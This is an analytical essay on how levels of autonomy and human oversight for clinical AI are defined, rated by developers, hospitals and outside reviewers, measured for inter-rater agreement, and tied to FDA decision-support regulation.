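Suppose that radiologists in two departments must approve every AI report on a prostate MRI. In one department, the screen shows the scan, the area the software marked as suspicious and the software's confidence. In the other, it shows only the finished report. Both departments have a human in the loop, but radiologists in the second can't check the findings without opening the scan separately.

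Missing information is harder to handle than a wrong answer because everything on the screen may look normal. Shojaei and colleagues want scans with missing or corrupted image sequences to go to a radiologist, which works only if a person or a system detects the missing sequence. A similar problem arises when a clinician renews a prescription without knowing that a laboratory result is missing.

*'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) defines oversight partly by whether the decision-maker has enough information when they must intervene. Its study of clinical teams in England and Wales describes senior doctors questioning junior ones about their recommendations. A junior doctor can explain the reasoning, admit to being unsure and mention something that isn't in the notes. A reviewer who receives only a label from the software can't question it in this way.

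Reviewers also differ in accuracy. In the data that Fransen and colleagues used, radiologists caught 83% of significant cancers at University Medical Center Groningen, 86% at the other Dutch hospital and 95% in Trondheim. Their specificity was 58%, 54% and 78%, respectively. The hospitals had different patients and scanners, so these differences may not reflect skill alone. Still, the same rule, that a radiologist reads the uncertain scans, could protect patients more at one hospital than at another. Years of experience may also be a poor guide to accuracy, because the Trondheim radiologists had the fewest, between two and seven.

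Two departments with equally good radiologists can differ in how much time those radiologists have for each scan. If software removes the clearest scans, the remaining ones are likely to be harder on average. Radiologists have more time for each remaining scan if their department keeps their hours unchanged, but no extra time for the harder work if it cuts their hours in proportion to the number of scans. Cutting the hours doesn't change the department's declared level. Shojaei and colleagues doubt that hospitals can rely mainly on clinicians staying alert, and warn that passing the checks to less experienced staff may only move the workload and create new risks.

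The word "human" also suggests one person, although much clinical oversight is done by teams. A trainee approving AI reports alone at night would meet the same definition as one who can ask a consultant in the next room. Morgan and colleagues point out that seniority can also hinder oversight, because junior staff may hesitate to contradict a superior or even to mention a relevant fact. They add that if software takes over the routine work that trainees learn from, the next generation of reviewers may be less able to notice its mistakes.

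### Escalation rules, case numbers and updates

Two systems might each send 30% of cases to a doctor but choose the cases differently. Safin and Balta distinguish between a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step every time, and an escalation, in which an AI agent stops because of its own assessment of the situation. For example, one hospital might send every patient with a previous cancer to a doctor, while another sends the cases in which the software reports low confidence. The second rule may use the doctors' time better, but it offers no protection when the software is confident and wrong, because those cases are never sent to a doctor.

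Somebody also has to decide how much doubt sends a scan to a radiologist. Fransen and colleagues measured doubt as the spread between the 15 scores and chose a cut-off for each hospital that balanced missed cancers against false alarms. The cut-off was 0.094 at University Medical Center Groningen, 0.087 at the second Dutch hospital and 0.037 in Trondheim. Roughly a third of scans at each hospital counted as certain. If Trondheim had used the Groningen cut-off, more scans would have counted as certain and fewer would have gone to a radiologist, but the declared level would still have been "semi-autonomous". Fransen and colleagues conclude that each hospital needs its own cut-off, so one that a developer has set for all its customers deserves some suspicion.

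Case volume affects the amount of harm and the chance of noticing it. Suppose software clears 20% of prostate scans, and one in 200 cleared patients has a significant cancer. At the same level of autonomy and accuracy, a hospital that performs 500 scans a year would miss one cancer every two years on average, while a network that performs 50,000 would miss 50 a year.

The small hospital would find it harder to discover the problem, though. Shojaei and colleagues suggest that radiologists reread a random, fixed proportion of the cleared scans. If the proportion were 5%, the small hospital would reread five scans a year, and the chance that they included a missed cancer would be about 2.5%. The network would reread 500, with a chance above 90%. A fixed percentage therefore provides almost no check in small hospitals, which would need to reread a larger share or pool their results.

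Finally, a level describes a system at one moment. An update might change the threshold so that software clears 20% of scans instead of 10%, and a hospital installing it would have no obvious reason to change the label. Shojaei and colleagues want hospitals to record who approved such a change, what they checked, and whether borderline cases temporarily went to radiologists. Autonomy can also fall. If the software starts missing cancers on images from one type of scanner, the hospital may have to stop it from clearing those scans while still letting it clear others. Two hospitals could then have the same product and the same declared level, but different rules for similar patients.

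### Several ratings instead of one

Four proposals from 2026 replace the single number with several. Wu and colleagues want reports on clinical robots to describe four linked dimensions:

- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable

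They propose this so that one label doesn't hide important differences. It would separate the thyroid robot from the remote-controlled ultrasound, for example. But they then sort systems into four overall levels (low, assistant, task-based and high), which puts the thyroid scan and the aortic repair in the same level again. The overall levels aren't always clear. They list robotic tremor compensation, which steadies a surgeon's instruments, as low autonomy in one place and assistant-level in another. Severity of harm is not one of the four dimensions, although they say elsewhere that the same capability can carry very different risks.

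*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) was written for the oil company ExxonMobil, not for hospitals. It gives each AI agent two ratings from 1 to 5, one for what the agent can technically do and one for what the organisation allows it to do. The second rating cannot exceed the first. Reviewers then consider the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable, and lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the agent needs to be redesigned.

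A hospital that runs DERM with a second read could then report that the software can discharge patients on its own but isn't allowed to. However, the permitted level is still one number, so it can't describe a prostate system with different permissions for different patients unless the hospital rates each group separately.

Safin and Balta, who work mainly on public administration, separate autonomy from agency. For autonomy, they adapt the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. Agency, which also has five levels, is what the system can perceive and affect. At the first level, the system can only reason about material it has been given. At the second, it can use safe internal tools, and at the third, it can read outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as saving a draft. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to reverse, such as making a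 payment or a final entry in an official record.

An agent that searches patient records all night and posts a list for the morning staff would have high autonomy but low agency. An agent that places a drug order only when a doctor tells it to would have high agency but low autonomy. Safin and Balta argue that high autonomy is workable when agency is low, because an agent that can only read can't alter any official record. This is less reassuring in medicine, where information alone can cause serious harm. A patient wrongly told that they don't have cancer may go home and stop looking for a diagnosis.

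Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, address harm directly. They assign each agent to one of four risk tiers, according to the worst plausible result of an error in its intended use:

| Tier | Type of use | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Administration | Disrupt work, breach privacy or break rules, with little direct effect on patient safety |
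| R1 | Information for patients | Misinform patients or worsen how they manage their own health |
| R2 | Clinical decision support | Influence diagnosis, triage or treatment, even if a clinician signs off |
| R3 | Direct or time-critical action | Cause immediate harm |

Xu and colleagues combine the tiers with four levels of autonomy. At A0 an agent only makes suggestions, and at A1 it writes drafts that a human must approve. At A2 it can act, but must pass certain checks and get human authorisation for sensitive steps. At A3 it completes tasks without step-by-step approval. Among the 223 studies in their survey, they found no fully autonomous A3 deployment. The survey covers agents and excludes software that only makes a single prediction, so this finding doesn't contradict the reports about DERM.

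The tiers are the most useful addition in the four proposals, since they would separate a scheduling error from a wrong drug dose. Their weakness is that Xu and colleagues list minimum controls for each autonomy level but mostly don't vary them by tier. A suggestion about a billing code (R0) therefore comes with largely the same controls as a suggestion about a diagnosis (R2).

### Keeping the profile short

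More ratings also mean more work and more chances to fill in a form carelessly. Zheng and colleagues warn that people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it, particularly when lawyers, risk managers and engineers all have to use it. *An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments*, a proposal from computer security, rates each action on seven factors as low, medium or high, which allows 2,187 combinations. A patient or a hospital manager can't compare systems across that many combinations. Rating seven factors also gives a developer who is inclined to be generous more chances to inflate the result.

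The same proposal simplifies the rating by counting an action as high-risk if at least two of its seven factors are high. One high factor is enough if the organisation has defined that situation as critical in advance, and some actions are prohibited whatever their score. In medicine these exceptions would matter more than the rule, because a single irreversible action can kill a patient even if the other six factors are reassuring. *The VIBE-HI framework*, written for clinicians who build software with AI, has only four questions, each with a lower-risk and a higher-risk answer. Two would suit clinical AI in general: whether the clinician can verify the output independently, and whether it affects one person or a whole institution.

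A short profile seems the better choice if it keeps the facts most likely to change a decision about safety. The most important is which patients receive no human review before the result takes effect. An average level hides this group completely, and no reviewer is there to catch a missed diagnosis. The second is the worst plausible error and the time available to correct it. Without that, a repeatable scan and an aortic operation look alike. The third is whether the reviewer can check the answer, which depends on the display, the reviewer's skill and the time they have. If they can't, the presence of a "human in the loop" doesn't show that the patient is any safer.

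The escalation rule belongs in the profile too, because it determines who goes unreviewed and can change with an update. Case volume matters for planning audits, but a hospital can report it as a number without rating it. The stage of the work needs its own entry only when an earlier automated step limits what the reviewer can see.

Here is what such a profile might look like for the prostate pathway of Shojaei and colleagues and the aortic repair that Wu and colleagues describe:

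| Question | Prostate MRI pathway | Automatic aortic repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets no human review before the result takes effect? | Men whose scans the software confidently clears | Nobody, because a surgeon supervises each operation |
| What is the worst plausible error, and how long is there to correct it? | A missed cancer, possibly with months to find it if something else raises suspicion | A misplaced graft, with very little time |
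| Can the reviewer check the answer? | Yes for the scans that reach a radiologist, but only a sample of the cleared ones would | The surgeon watches from a console and can take over |
| Who set the rule for involving a human, and for which software version? | The hospital would have to say | The surgeon sets the takeover threshold, and the hospital would have to give the version |

It is useful to know when an answer is incomplete. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives systems without a profile a separate status, "U". The institution must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. Hospitals could treat blank entries the same way, so that leaving out an awkward answer would not help anyone get approval.

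A developer or hospital would still fill in the profile itself and could get it wrong, but its answers would be easier to check than a level. A rating of "semi-autonomous" is hard to disprove, but a hospital that claims a radiologist reads every uncertain scan can look up whether one did.

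## How a level is assigned, and whether raters agree

Someone has to examine the product and decide what to report, whether the hospital uses a single level or a short profile. The published scales define their levels, but most leave the rating procedure largely to the reader. Although the steps are fairly simple, nearly all of them require a judgement on which two careful people could differ.

In a hypothetical example, an emergency department installs software that checks brain scans for bleeding. When the software flags a possible bleed, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's reading list. It also measures the volume of the bleed and drafts a sentence about it for the radiologist's report.

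### The rating, step by step

The rater first decides what the rating applies to. The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), a form from an American group that writes standards for medical AI, distinguishes three things. The "model" is the mathematics. The "solution" is the model plus the hardware and other software it needs. The "system" is the whole thing in use, including the staff in the workflow. Only the system can have an oversight level, because the other two don't include people, so a developer who rates the model alone has to make assumptions about the staff.

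It can also be unclear where one product ends and another begins. *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* (Carey) reports on researchers who sorted 1,016 authorisations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found only 736 different devices, because a device can receive a new authorisation when its developer updates it. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) grouped older robots with the newest version from the same company, then rated each robot by the most autonomous thing it could do. This makes sense for a survey, but it could give a hospital's older machine its successor's rating.

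The rater then lists the product's functions. The brain-scan software seems to have three: reordering the list, measuring the bleed and drafting the sentence. But a rater could treat "finding bleeds and reordering the list" as part of reading the scan. Since a radiologist eventually reads every scan, that rater might conclude that a human reviews everything the software does. Listing the reordering separately shows that the software does it alone.

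For each function, the rater works out who makes the decision and who carries it out. "Who decides?" is often too vague a question. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, describe a more precise version from an international technical report on medical electrical equipment. It divides the work into generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. Here is how the brain-scan software might look:

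| Function | Generates the option | Selects it | Executes it | Monitors the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the reading list | Software | Software | Software | Radiologist, when reading the scans |
| Measuring the bleed | Software | Radiologist, who can use or ignore the figure | Radiologist, by including it in the report | Radiologist |
| Drafting a sentence | Software | Radiologist, who can edit or delete it | Radiologist, by signing the report | Radiologist |

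The rater still has to judge what counts as a clinical decision. If software that reorders a radiologist's list misses a bleed, that patient's scan stays where it was while others move ahead of it, and the radiologist may read it too late. It therefore seems right to treat the order of the list as a clinical decision, at least in an emergency department. Someone who reserves the word "decision" for diagnosis and treatment would disagree.

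*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) provides three categories for assigning a level. A device is "assistive" if users have to confirm or approve its information or decision. It provides "autonomous information" if clinicians can use its output in their own decision without confirming it, and an "autonomous decision" if it makes the decision itself. In this example, the drafted sentence is assistive and the reordering is an autonomous decision. The measurement could be assistive or autonomous information, depending on whether the instructions require the radiologist to confirm it.

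If the hospital wants one rating for the whole product, the rater has to combine these answers. Rating the product by its most autonomous function gives "autonomous decision", while rating it by its most typical one probably gives "assistive". Using the most autonomous function is safer because nobody would catch that function's mistakes in time. But the rater should count only the functions the hospital has switched on. Otherwise, a department that turned off the reordering would report autonomy that its patients never encounter.

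Some functions will still fall between two levels. Shujaat acknowledges that the examples in the dental framework may span adjacent levels, depending on how a practice uses the software and how much it delegates. The rater should probably write down both levels and the reason for the final choice, so the next rater can see that the case was close.

Finally, the rater records the evidence and the software version. For the drafted sentence, the evidence might be the line in the instructions that requires a signature and the hospital's reporting protocol. The version is easy to forget. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials of medical AI in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* and found that only 20% met the requirement to state the algorithm's version. If a rating omits the version, nobody can tell whether it still applies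 after an update.

### Why a developer and a hospital may give different answers

The developer of the brain-scan software sells it to many hospitals and can't observe them all, so it would most likely rate the product from its own instructions. Because these require a radiologist to sign the report, the developer would call the drafted sentence assistive.

Suppose one of those hospitals has no radiologist at night. Emergency doctors see the draft on the screen and act on it, and a radiologist signs the report in the morning. An honest rater at this hospital would say that for several hours, the draft influences treatment without a radiologist's review. The emergency doctor is still a human in the loop, but may not be able to check the scan. The hospital's description of the drafting function differs from the developer's, though both are accurate, because the hospital is describing one deployment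 rather than the design.

A hospital can also report more oversight than the developer does. The developer of DERM describes it as able to work without oversight, but a hospital that buys the optional second read could truthfully report that a dermatologist reviews every discharge.

European device law has a similar problem. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law uses software's intended purpose to determine whether it informs or drives a clinical decision, but the software's influence in practice depends on how people behave. A developer can state the purpose with authority but has to guess how people will behave. The hospital can observe this more easily, though it may know less about the software, such as how it handles a blurred scan.

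Neither organisation should therefore copy the other's level. The developer could rate each function as designed, and the hospital could then rate the same functions as its staff use them. If the two ratings differ, the reason is useful to know. In the night-time example, the hospital would learn that its practice no longer matched the instructions.

### A form with a reporter and a reviewer

The Coalition for Health AI's checklist shows how an organisation might divide this work between people. Teams complete it during planning, before a small pilot, before full deployment and at intervals afterwards. The June 2024 form for the stage before full deployment has 56 criteria, mostly phrased as yes-or-no questions.

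A "reporter" collects documents from people who know the subject, such as data engineers or clinicians, and explains how they bear on each criterion. The reporter also logs a code for each document, who provided it and where to find it. A "reviewer" reads the evidence and marks each criterion as met, partly met, not met or not applicable. A table at the front records the version of the document, the application and the model, and the name of everyone who has worked on the form.

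The sample answers show why a second person helps. In one, the reporter states that emergency admissions fell after a hospital introduced an AI tool, and that outcomes were similar for all groups except Black patients, who had more admissions after discharge at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the criterion as only partly met and asks which threshold the team selected and why. The reporter had disclosed the problem, but the reviewer noticed that the explanation was incomplete.

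However, the reviewer can be an executive at the reporter's own organisation. In the form's sample version table, for a childhood asthma tool, the first reporter and the reviewer both work at the Mayo Clinic, although a second reporter comes from an outside consultancy. The Coalition for Health AI says organisations should ideally also get an independent outside review, but describes the checklist as primarily a tool for self-reporting and self-review. An internal reviewer may be reluctant to delay a colleague's project. Even an outside reviewer mostly sees the documents the reporter has collected, and may not notice if one is missing.

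None of the 56 criteria requires the reporter to state an oversight level. The two closest cover whether responsibility for decisions is clear and legally vetted, and whether the hospital has a plan, such as a human in the loop or an override, for when clinicians disagree with the AI. A reporter could truthfully answer "yes" to both for the brain-scan software without mentioning that it reorders the list by itself.

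Two other criteria are more useful because they concern what staff actually do. One is whether the hospital documents cases in which users act differently than expected. The other is whether it has the data and methods to tell if staff are using the AI as intended. A hospital that answered both properly might find that its emergency doctors were relying on the drafts at night.

The form could include oversight without much extra work, because it already calls for a licensed clinician to classify the clinical risk. The same clinician could list which outputs take effect before a person reviews them, and the reviewer could then look for evidence that the list is complete.

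### What outside raters found

Outside researchers have also rated products, usually from public documents. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* covers 104 machine-learning devices that the FDA approved between May 2021 and April 2023. It classifies 52% as assistive, 27% as autonomous information and 21% as autonomous decision.

This extended earlier research on 49 devices, which covered 59 FDA approvals up to February 2020. Of the 49 devices, 23 were assistive (47%), 12 provided autonomous information (24%) and 14 provided autonomous decisions (29%). The later group had a smaller share of devices that make autonomous decisions, but with so few devices the difference could easily be due to chance.

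The category names can be misleading. In the earlier group, most of the devices classed as making autonomous decisions flagged urgent scans for a radiologist, much like the imaginary bleed detector, so "autonomous decision" usually meant moving a patient up a queue. The retinal screening software IDx-DR was also in this category.

The "assistive" category has a different weakness. The researchers largely relied on whether a device's approved description of its use required clinicians to confirm the results or left them responsible for the decision. Software that measured something on a scan could therefore be in either of the first two categories, depending on how its developer and the FDA worded the description. A developer could make a product "assistive" by adding a disclaimer, without changing the software or how clinicians work.

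Martindale and colleagues rated AI in trials published after September 2020, using the five levels of Bitterman, Aerts and Mak. Their search ended in September 2022, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. They were able to rate 63 of the 65 trials:

| Level | Trials |
|---|---|
| Data presentation | 27 |
| Clinical decision support | 14 |
| Conditional automation | 6 |
| High automation | 16 |
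| Full automation | 0 |

About a quarter of these trials (16 of 65) involved high automation, which means that no clinician backs up or validates the AI. The 65 trials included chatbots for exercise coaching and mental health, and software that personalised reminders about dental visits. Programs like these can reach a patient with no clinician in between, so they probably account for some of the 16. If so, we can't infer much from the figure about whether researchers were letting AI make dangerous decisions alone.

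Two of the 65 trials couldn't be rated, even though all 65 met a reporting requirement to explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions or other parts of care. A published description can therefore satisfy a formal reporting standard without making clear who was overseeing the AI.

The disagreement about what counts as autonomy is sharper for surgical robots. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that the machines it has cleared have no autonomy and need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues rated 49 of these robots on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). They put 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon does control every movement. But they put four at Level 2, where the robot can carry out a programmed task by itself, and three at Level 3, where it can also propose a plan for the individual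 patient.

One of the Level 3 robots, the TSolution One, prepares bone for a knee or hip implant. Its software designs a procedure for the patient, and the robot then cuts the bone while the surgeon watches and can intervene. This is hard to describe as continuous control by the surgeon. Of the other two Level 3 robots, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair for transplants.

Lee and colleagues read manufacturers' websites as well as FDA documents, and the two didn't always match. The FDA documents mentioned machine learning for two robots. Manufacturers advertised AI or machine learning for three more, but the FDA summaries didn't mention it. Machine learning isn't the same as autonomy, but the discrepancy shows that a rating can depend on which documents the rater reads.

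The largest classifications don't cover autonomy. The 2025 taxonomy that Carey describes sorts devices by clinical purpose, the AI's task and the type of data. About 84% of the 736 devices help to assess patients, for instance by diagnosing or monitoring them, and the rest help with interventions such as surgery. The researchers could often classify a whole group at once, because devices with the same FDA product code do the same job. This wouldn't work for oversight, because hospitals that use triage programs with the same code may have very different staff.

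The FDA is authorising AI devices much faster than anyone is rating them for autonomy. Its list had 691 AI devices by October 2023, according to *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, and 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The two studies with the three categories rated only 153 devices between them. According to The Medical Futurist, none of the authorised devices uses generative AI or a large language model, so ratings based on the FDA's list will miss the language models that draft replies to patients.

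### Measuring agreement

If two people rate the same systems, the obvious way to measure their agreement is to count how often they choose the same level. This can be misleading when most systems belong at one level. Suppose that two raters classify 100 systems as follows:

| | Rater B: human decides | Rater B: system decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: human decides** | 80 | 7 |
| **Rater A: system decides** | 7 | 6 |

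The two raters agree on 86 systems, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because each answers "human decides" 87% of the time. If they assigned answers at random in those proportions, both would say "human decides" for about 75.7% of systems (0.87 × 0.87) and "system decides" for about 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13), so they would agree about 77.4% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

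κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Interobserver agreement between artificial intelligence models* lists the usual bands, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is only "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

The low kappa reflects a real problem. At least one rater chose "system decides" for 20 of the 100 systems, but both chose it for only six. The raters therefore disagreed on 14 of the 20 systems that a hospital's safety committee would care about most. If they had instead agreed on 43 systems of each kind and split on the other 14, their agreement would still be 86%, but kappa would be 0.72.

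The surgical robots show how little the raw percentage can mean. Someone who labelled all 49 robots Level 1 without reading anything would agree with Lee and colleagues on 42 of them, also 86%, but kappa would be zero.

On longer scales, simple kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, so confusing Level 1 with Level 2 counts the same as confusing Level 1 with Level 5. Raters can instead use weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, or an intraclass correlation, which also takes the distance between ratings into account.

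There is little evidence on how well raters agree about autonomy. In the research on the 49 earlier devices, two investigators rated each device independently. Their intraclass correlation was 0.97 for the level of autonomy, which is excellent, but only 0.70 for the stage of the clinician's thinking that the device automated, such as analysing information or selecting a decision. The investigators apparently found it harder to judge what the software did than how far clinicians had to confirm its output.

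However, the two raters belonged to the team that had devised the categories, and they had presumably discussed what "assistive" meant many times. A hospital manager and a salesperson seeing the definitions for the first time would probably agree less often. Agreement was probably also easier because there were only three categories and the documents often stated plainly who was responsible for the decision.

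Neither of the other two autonomy reviews gives an agreement statistic for the levels. In Martindale and colleagues' review, two people extracted the data independently and settled conflicts by discussion. They disagreed several times over two items on the reporting checklist because it wasn't clear where one ended and the other began. Overlapping levels could easily cause similar disagreements. In Lee and colleagues' review of surgical robots, a single researcher screened the records and identified the devices.

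Raters can agree closely on a large set of products if the question is simple. For *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, two people independently sorted 1,482 American and Australian listings by what the AI did, and they agreed on 1,427 (kappa 0.94). Agreement on oversight may be lower, because a listing usually makes clear whether software interprets an image or plans a treatment, but not always who looks at the result.

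### Agreement and accuracy

High agreement is evidence that different raters will reach the same answer (repeatability), but not that the answer is true of the care patients receive (validity).

In the night-time example, two outside raters read in the instructions that a radiologist must sign every report, and both classify the drafting function as assistive. Kappa could be close to 1. But the emergency doctors would still be acting on unsigned drafts, and every rater would have missed this because they all relied on the instructions. The figure of 0.97 has the same limitation, because the researchers rated the devices' intended use rather than their use in hospitals.

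The documents rarely contain the relevant evidence, so reading them more carefully wouldn't solve this. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined 717 radiology devices with submission documents. Only 56 of them (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop, and 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively. For most of the other devices, a rater could learn what the clinician was supposed to do, but not whether clinicians caught the software's mistakes. A hospital's own logs would be a better source of that evidence.

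Low agreement is still a warning about validity, because two raters who give the same deployment different levels on the same scale can't both be right. Raters may have disagreed in this way about surgical robots. Lee and colleagues put the bone-cutting TSolution One at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0* doesn't name a robot, but it calls the same kind of bone cutting a "level-4 action" on a six-level scale.

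Levels 3 and 4 seem to differ in the surgeon's part in choosing the plan. By Lee and colleagues' definitions, a Level 3 robot proposes plans and the surgeon selects or revises one, while a Level 4 robot selects the best plan itself and the surgeon only approves it. *Surgery 4.0* says that the surgeon "validates" a plan before the robot starts cutting, which could describe either level. In a busy operating theatre, it may be hard to tell whether a surgeon who accepts the software's first suggestion has selected it or only approved it.

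Definitions can also change as people repeat them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* cites the finding that 6% of robots are at Level 3, but describes that level as a robot performing entire tasks while a surgeon oversees it and can intervene. This leaves out the requirement that the robot propose a plan for the patient. Without that requirement, some Level 2 robots might also qualify, such as one that removes prostate tissue with a water jet once a treatment map is complete. If they did, the 6% would be too low. A developer who rated a new robot using the shorter definition could, without meaning to exaggerate, give it a higher level than Lee and colleagues would.

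### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared developers' own oversight ratings with those of independent raters. The raters in the studies above were independent, but they worked mainly from documents that developers had written, and they didn't compare their levels with levels the developers had chosen. Lee and colleagues disagreed with the FDA's position on surgical robots in seven of 49 cases, but that position is a regulator's general description, not a developer's rating of its own product.

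Such a study wouldn't be especially hard to run. Developers would rate each function of their products on a published scale. Two outside raters would then rate the same functions in the same product versions without seeing the developers' ratings. If the outside raters disagreed with each other as often as they disagreed with the developers, the scale would probably be the problem. If they agreed with each other but not with the developers, the developers' ratings would need explaining. Hospitals could also rate their own deployments, which would show how much of the disagreement came from differences in use.

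The researchers would have to report both kappa and the direction of the disagreements. In the earlier example, the raters split on 14 systems, seven each way. Suppose instead that one rater is the developer, and that in all 14 disagreements the developer answers "human decides" and the outside rater answers "system decides". They still agree on 86 systems, but kappa rises slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41. Judged by kappa alone, a developer who consistently overstated human involvement would look a little more reliable than one who made honest mistakes in both directions.

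Even a one-sided pattern of disagreement wouldn't prove that developers were slanting their answers, since they might know about a human check that the documents don't mention. The researchers could ask developers to show where in the workflow a person reviewed the output. If a developer could do so, the outside raters would have to change their answer.

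## What depends on the declared level

In the United States, a developer may avoid medical device regulation by designing software so that a clinician can review its advice. Autonomous software may instead help a doctor's office charge for a test that normally needs a specialist. The people choosing the level can therefore have a financial interest in the choice, with some gaining from declaring more human oversight and others from declaring less.

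Apart from the AMA's billing categories, the rules below depend on facts such as the product's intended use, its instructions and the job of the person who receives the output, rather than on the published autonomy scales. A developer who picks an oversight level usually determines these facts too.

### Decision support that isn't a medical device

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell software that qualifies without FDA clearance or approval. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

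- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, not a patient, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software.

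The independent-review condition comes closest to an oversight level. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in testing. The software should also display problems with the individual case, such as missing or corrupted data. A doctor could then see, for instance, that the software had recommended a drug without a recent kidney test.

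The doctor also needs time to review the software's advice. The FDA doesn't accept that clinicians can independently review advice on a critical, urgent decision, so software for such decisions remains a device. A program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain can also escape regulation, but software that does this for a recent back injury that may need immediate treatment can't. The 24 hours aren't a fixed limit, because an official said at a March 2026 town hall, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that some software warning of harm within a day might still meet the independent-review condition.

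The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people are in a hurry. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this controversial, because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper in support. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it doesn't show that hurried doctors review software well.

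A promise of human review doesn't exempt software that analyses images from the device rules. DERM, the retinal camera and the brain-scan software would all fail the condition on images even if a specialist checked every output. Two FDA examples show the boundary. If software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis for a clinician to revise and finalise, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. If the software also reads the scan to produce the findings, the FDA does intend to enforce them, although the clinician's job is the same.

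### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger found it unusual that the agency had made such changes without asking for public comment.

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a choice of recommendations. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley describes such software as potentially outside the definition of a device. The FDA officials at the town hall said instead that it still fails the condition on supporting a professional's decision, but that the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules against it. The difference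 matters to developers because the FDA could start enforcing the rules without any change in the law.

A doctor who is shown one antibiotic option has less to weigh than a doctor who is shown four. The revision therefore makes it easier to sell software that strongly influences decisions that a human formally makes. Large language models can also qualify if they let the clinician review the basis for their advice.

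The exemption pushes developers towards declaring more human oversight. In the National Law Review, lawyers at Katten advise developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labelling and screens that support independent clinical judgement, which is good evidence that the incentive exists. But a developer who follows this advice properly will also give doctors better information, so the incentive can improve the oversight itself.

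The condition is weak because it concerns what the developer intends. A developer can ask the FDA whether a product is a device, but often decides this alone. The FDA may request usability testing if it doubts that clinicians can review the advice, but it has no specific recommendations on what testing would be sufficient. If doctors at a hospital accepted every recommendation without reading it, that alone probably wouldn't turn exempt software into a device.

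### Less independence, less evidence

Developers of regulated devices may also gain from declaring less autonomy. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers obtain clearance, describes a grid with two axes. The first is how independently a function acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and the second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. The FDA would expect more evidence as either increased.

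Under the grid, a developer would benefit from adding supervision, but only up to a point, because the severity of an error counts separately and doesn't change with the declared level. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting a clot-dissolving treatment for stroke.

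Disclaimers may not help much either. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't make it less directive, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes this as a question the FDA is still considering. Reviewers would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, so a developer couldn't make its software look safe by passing every case to a human.

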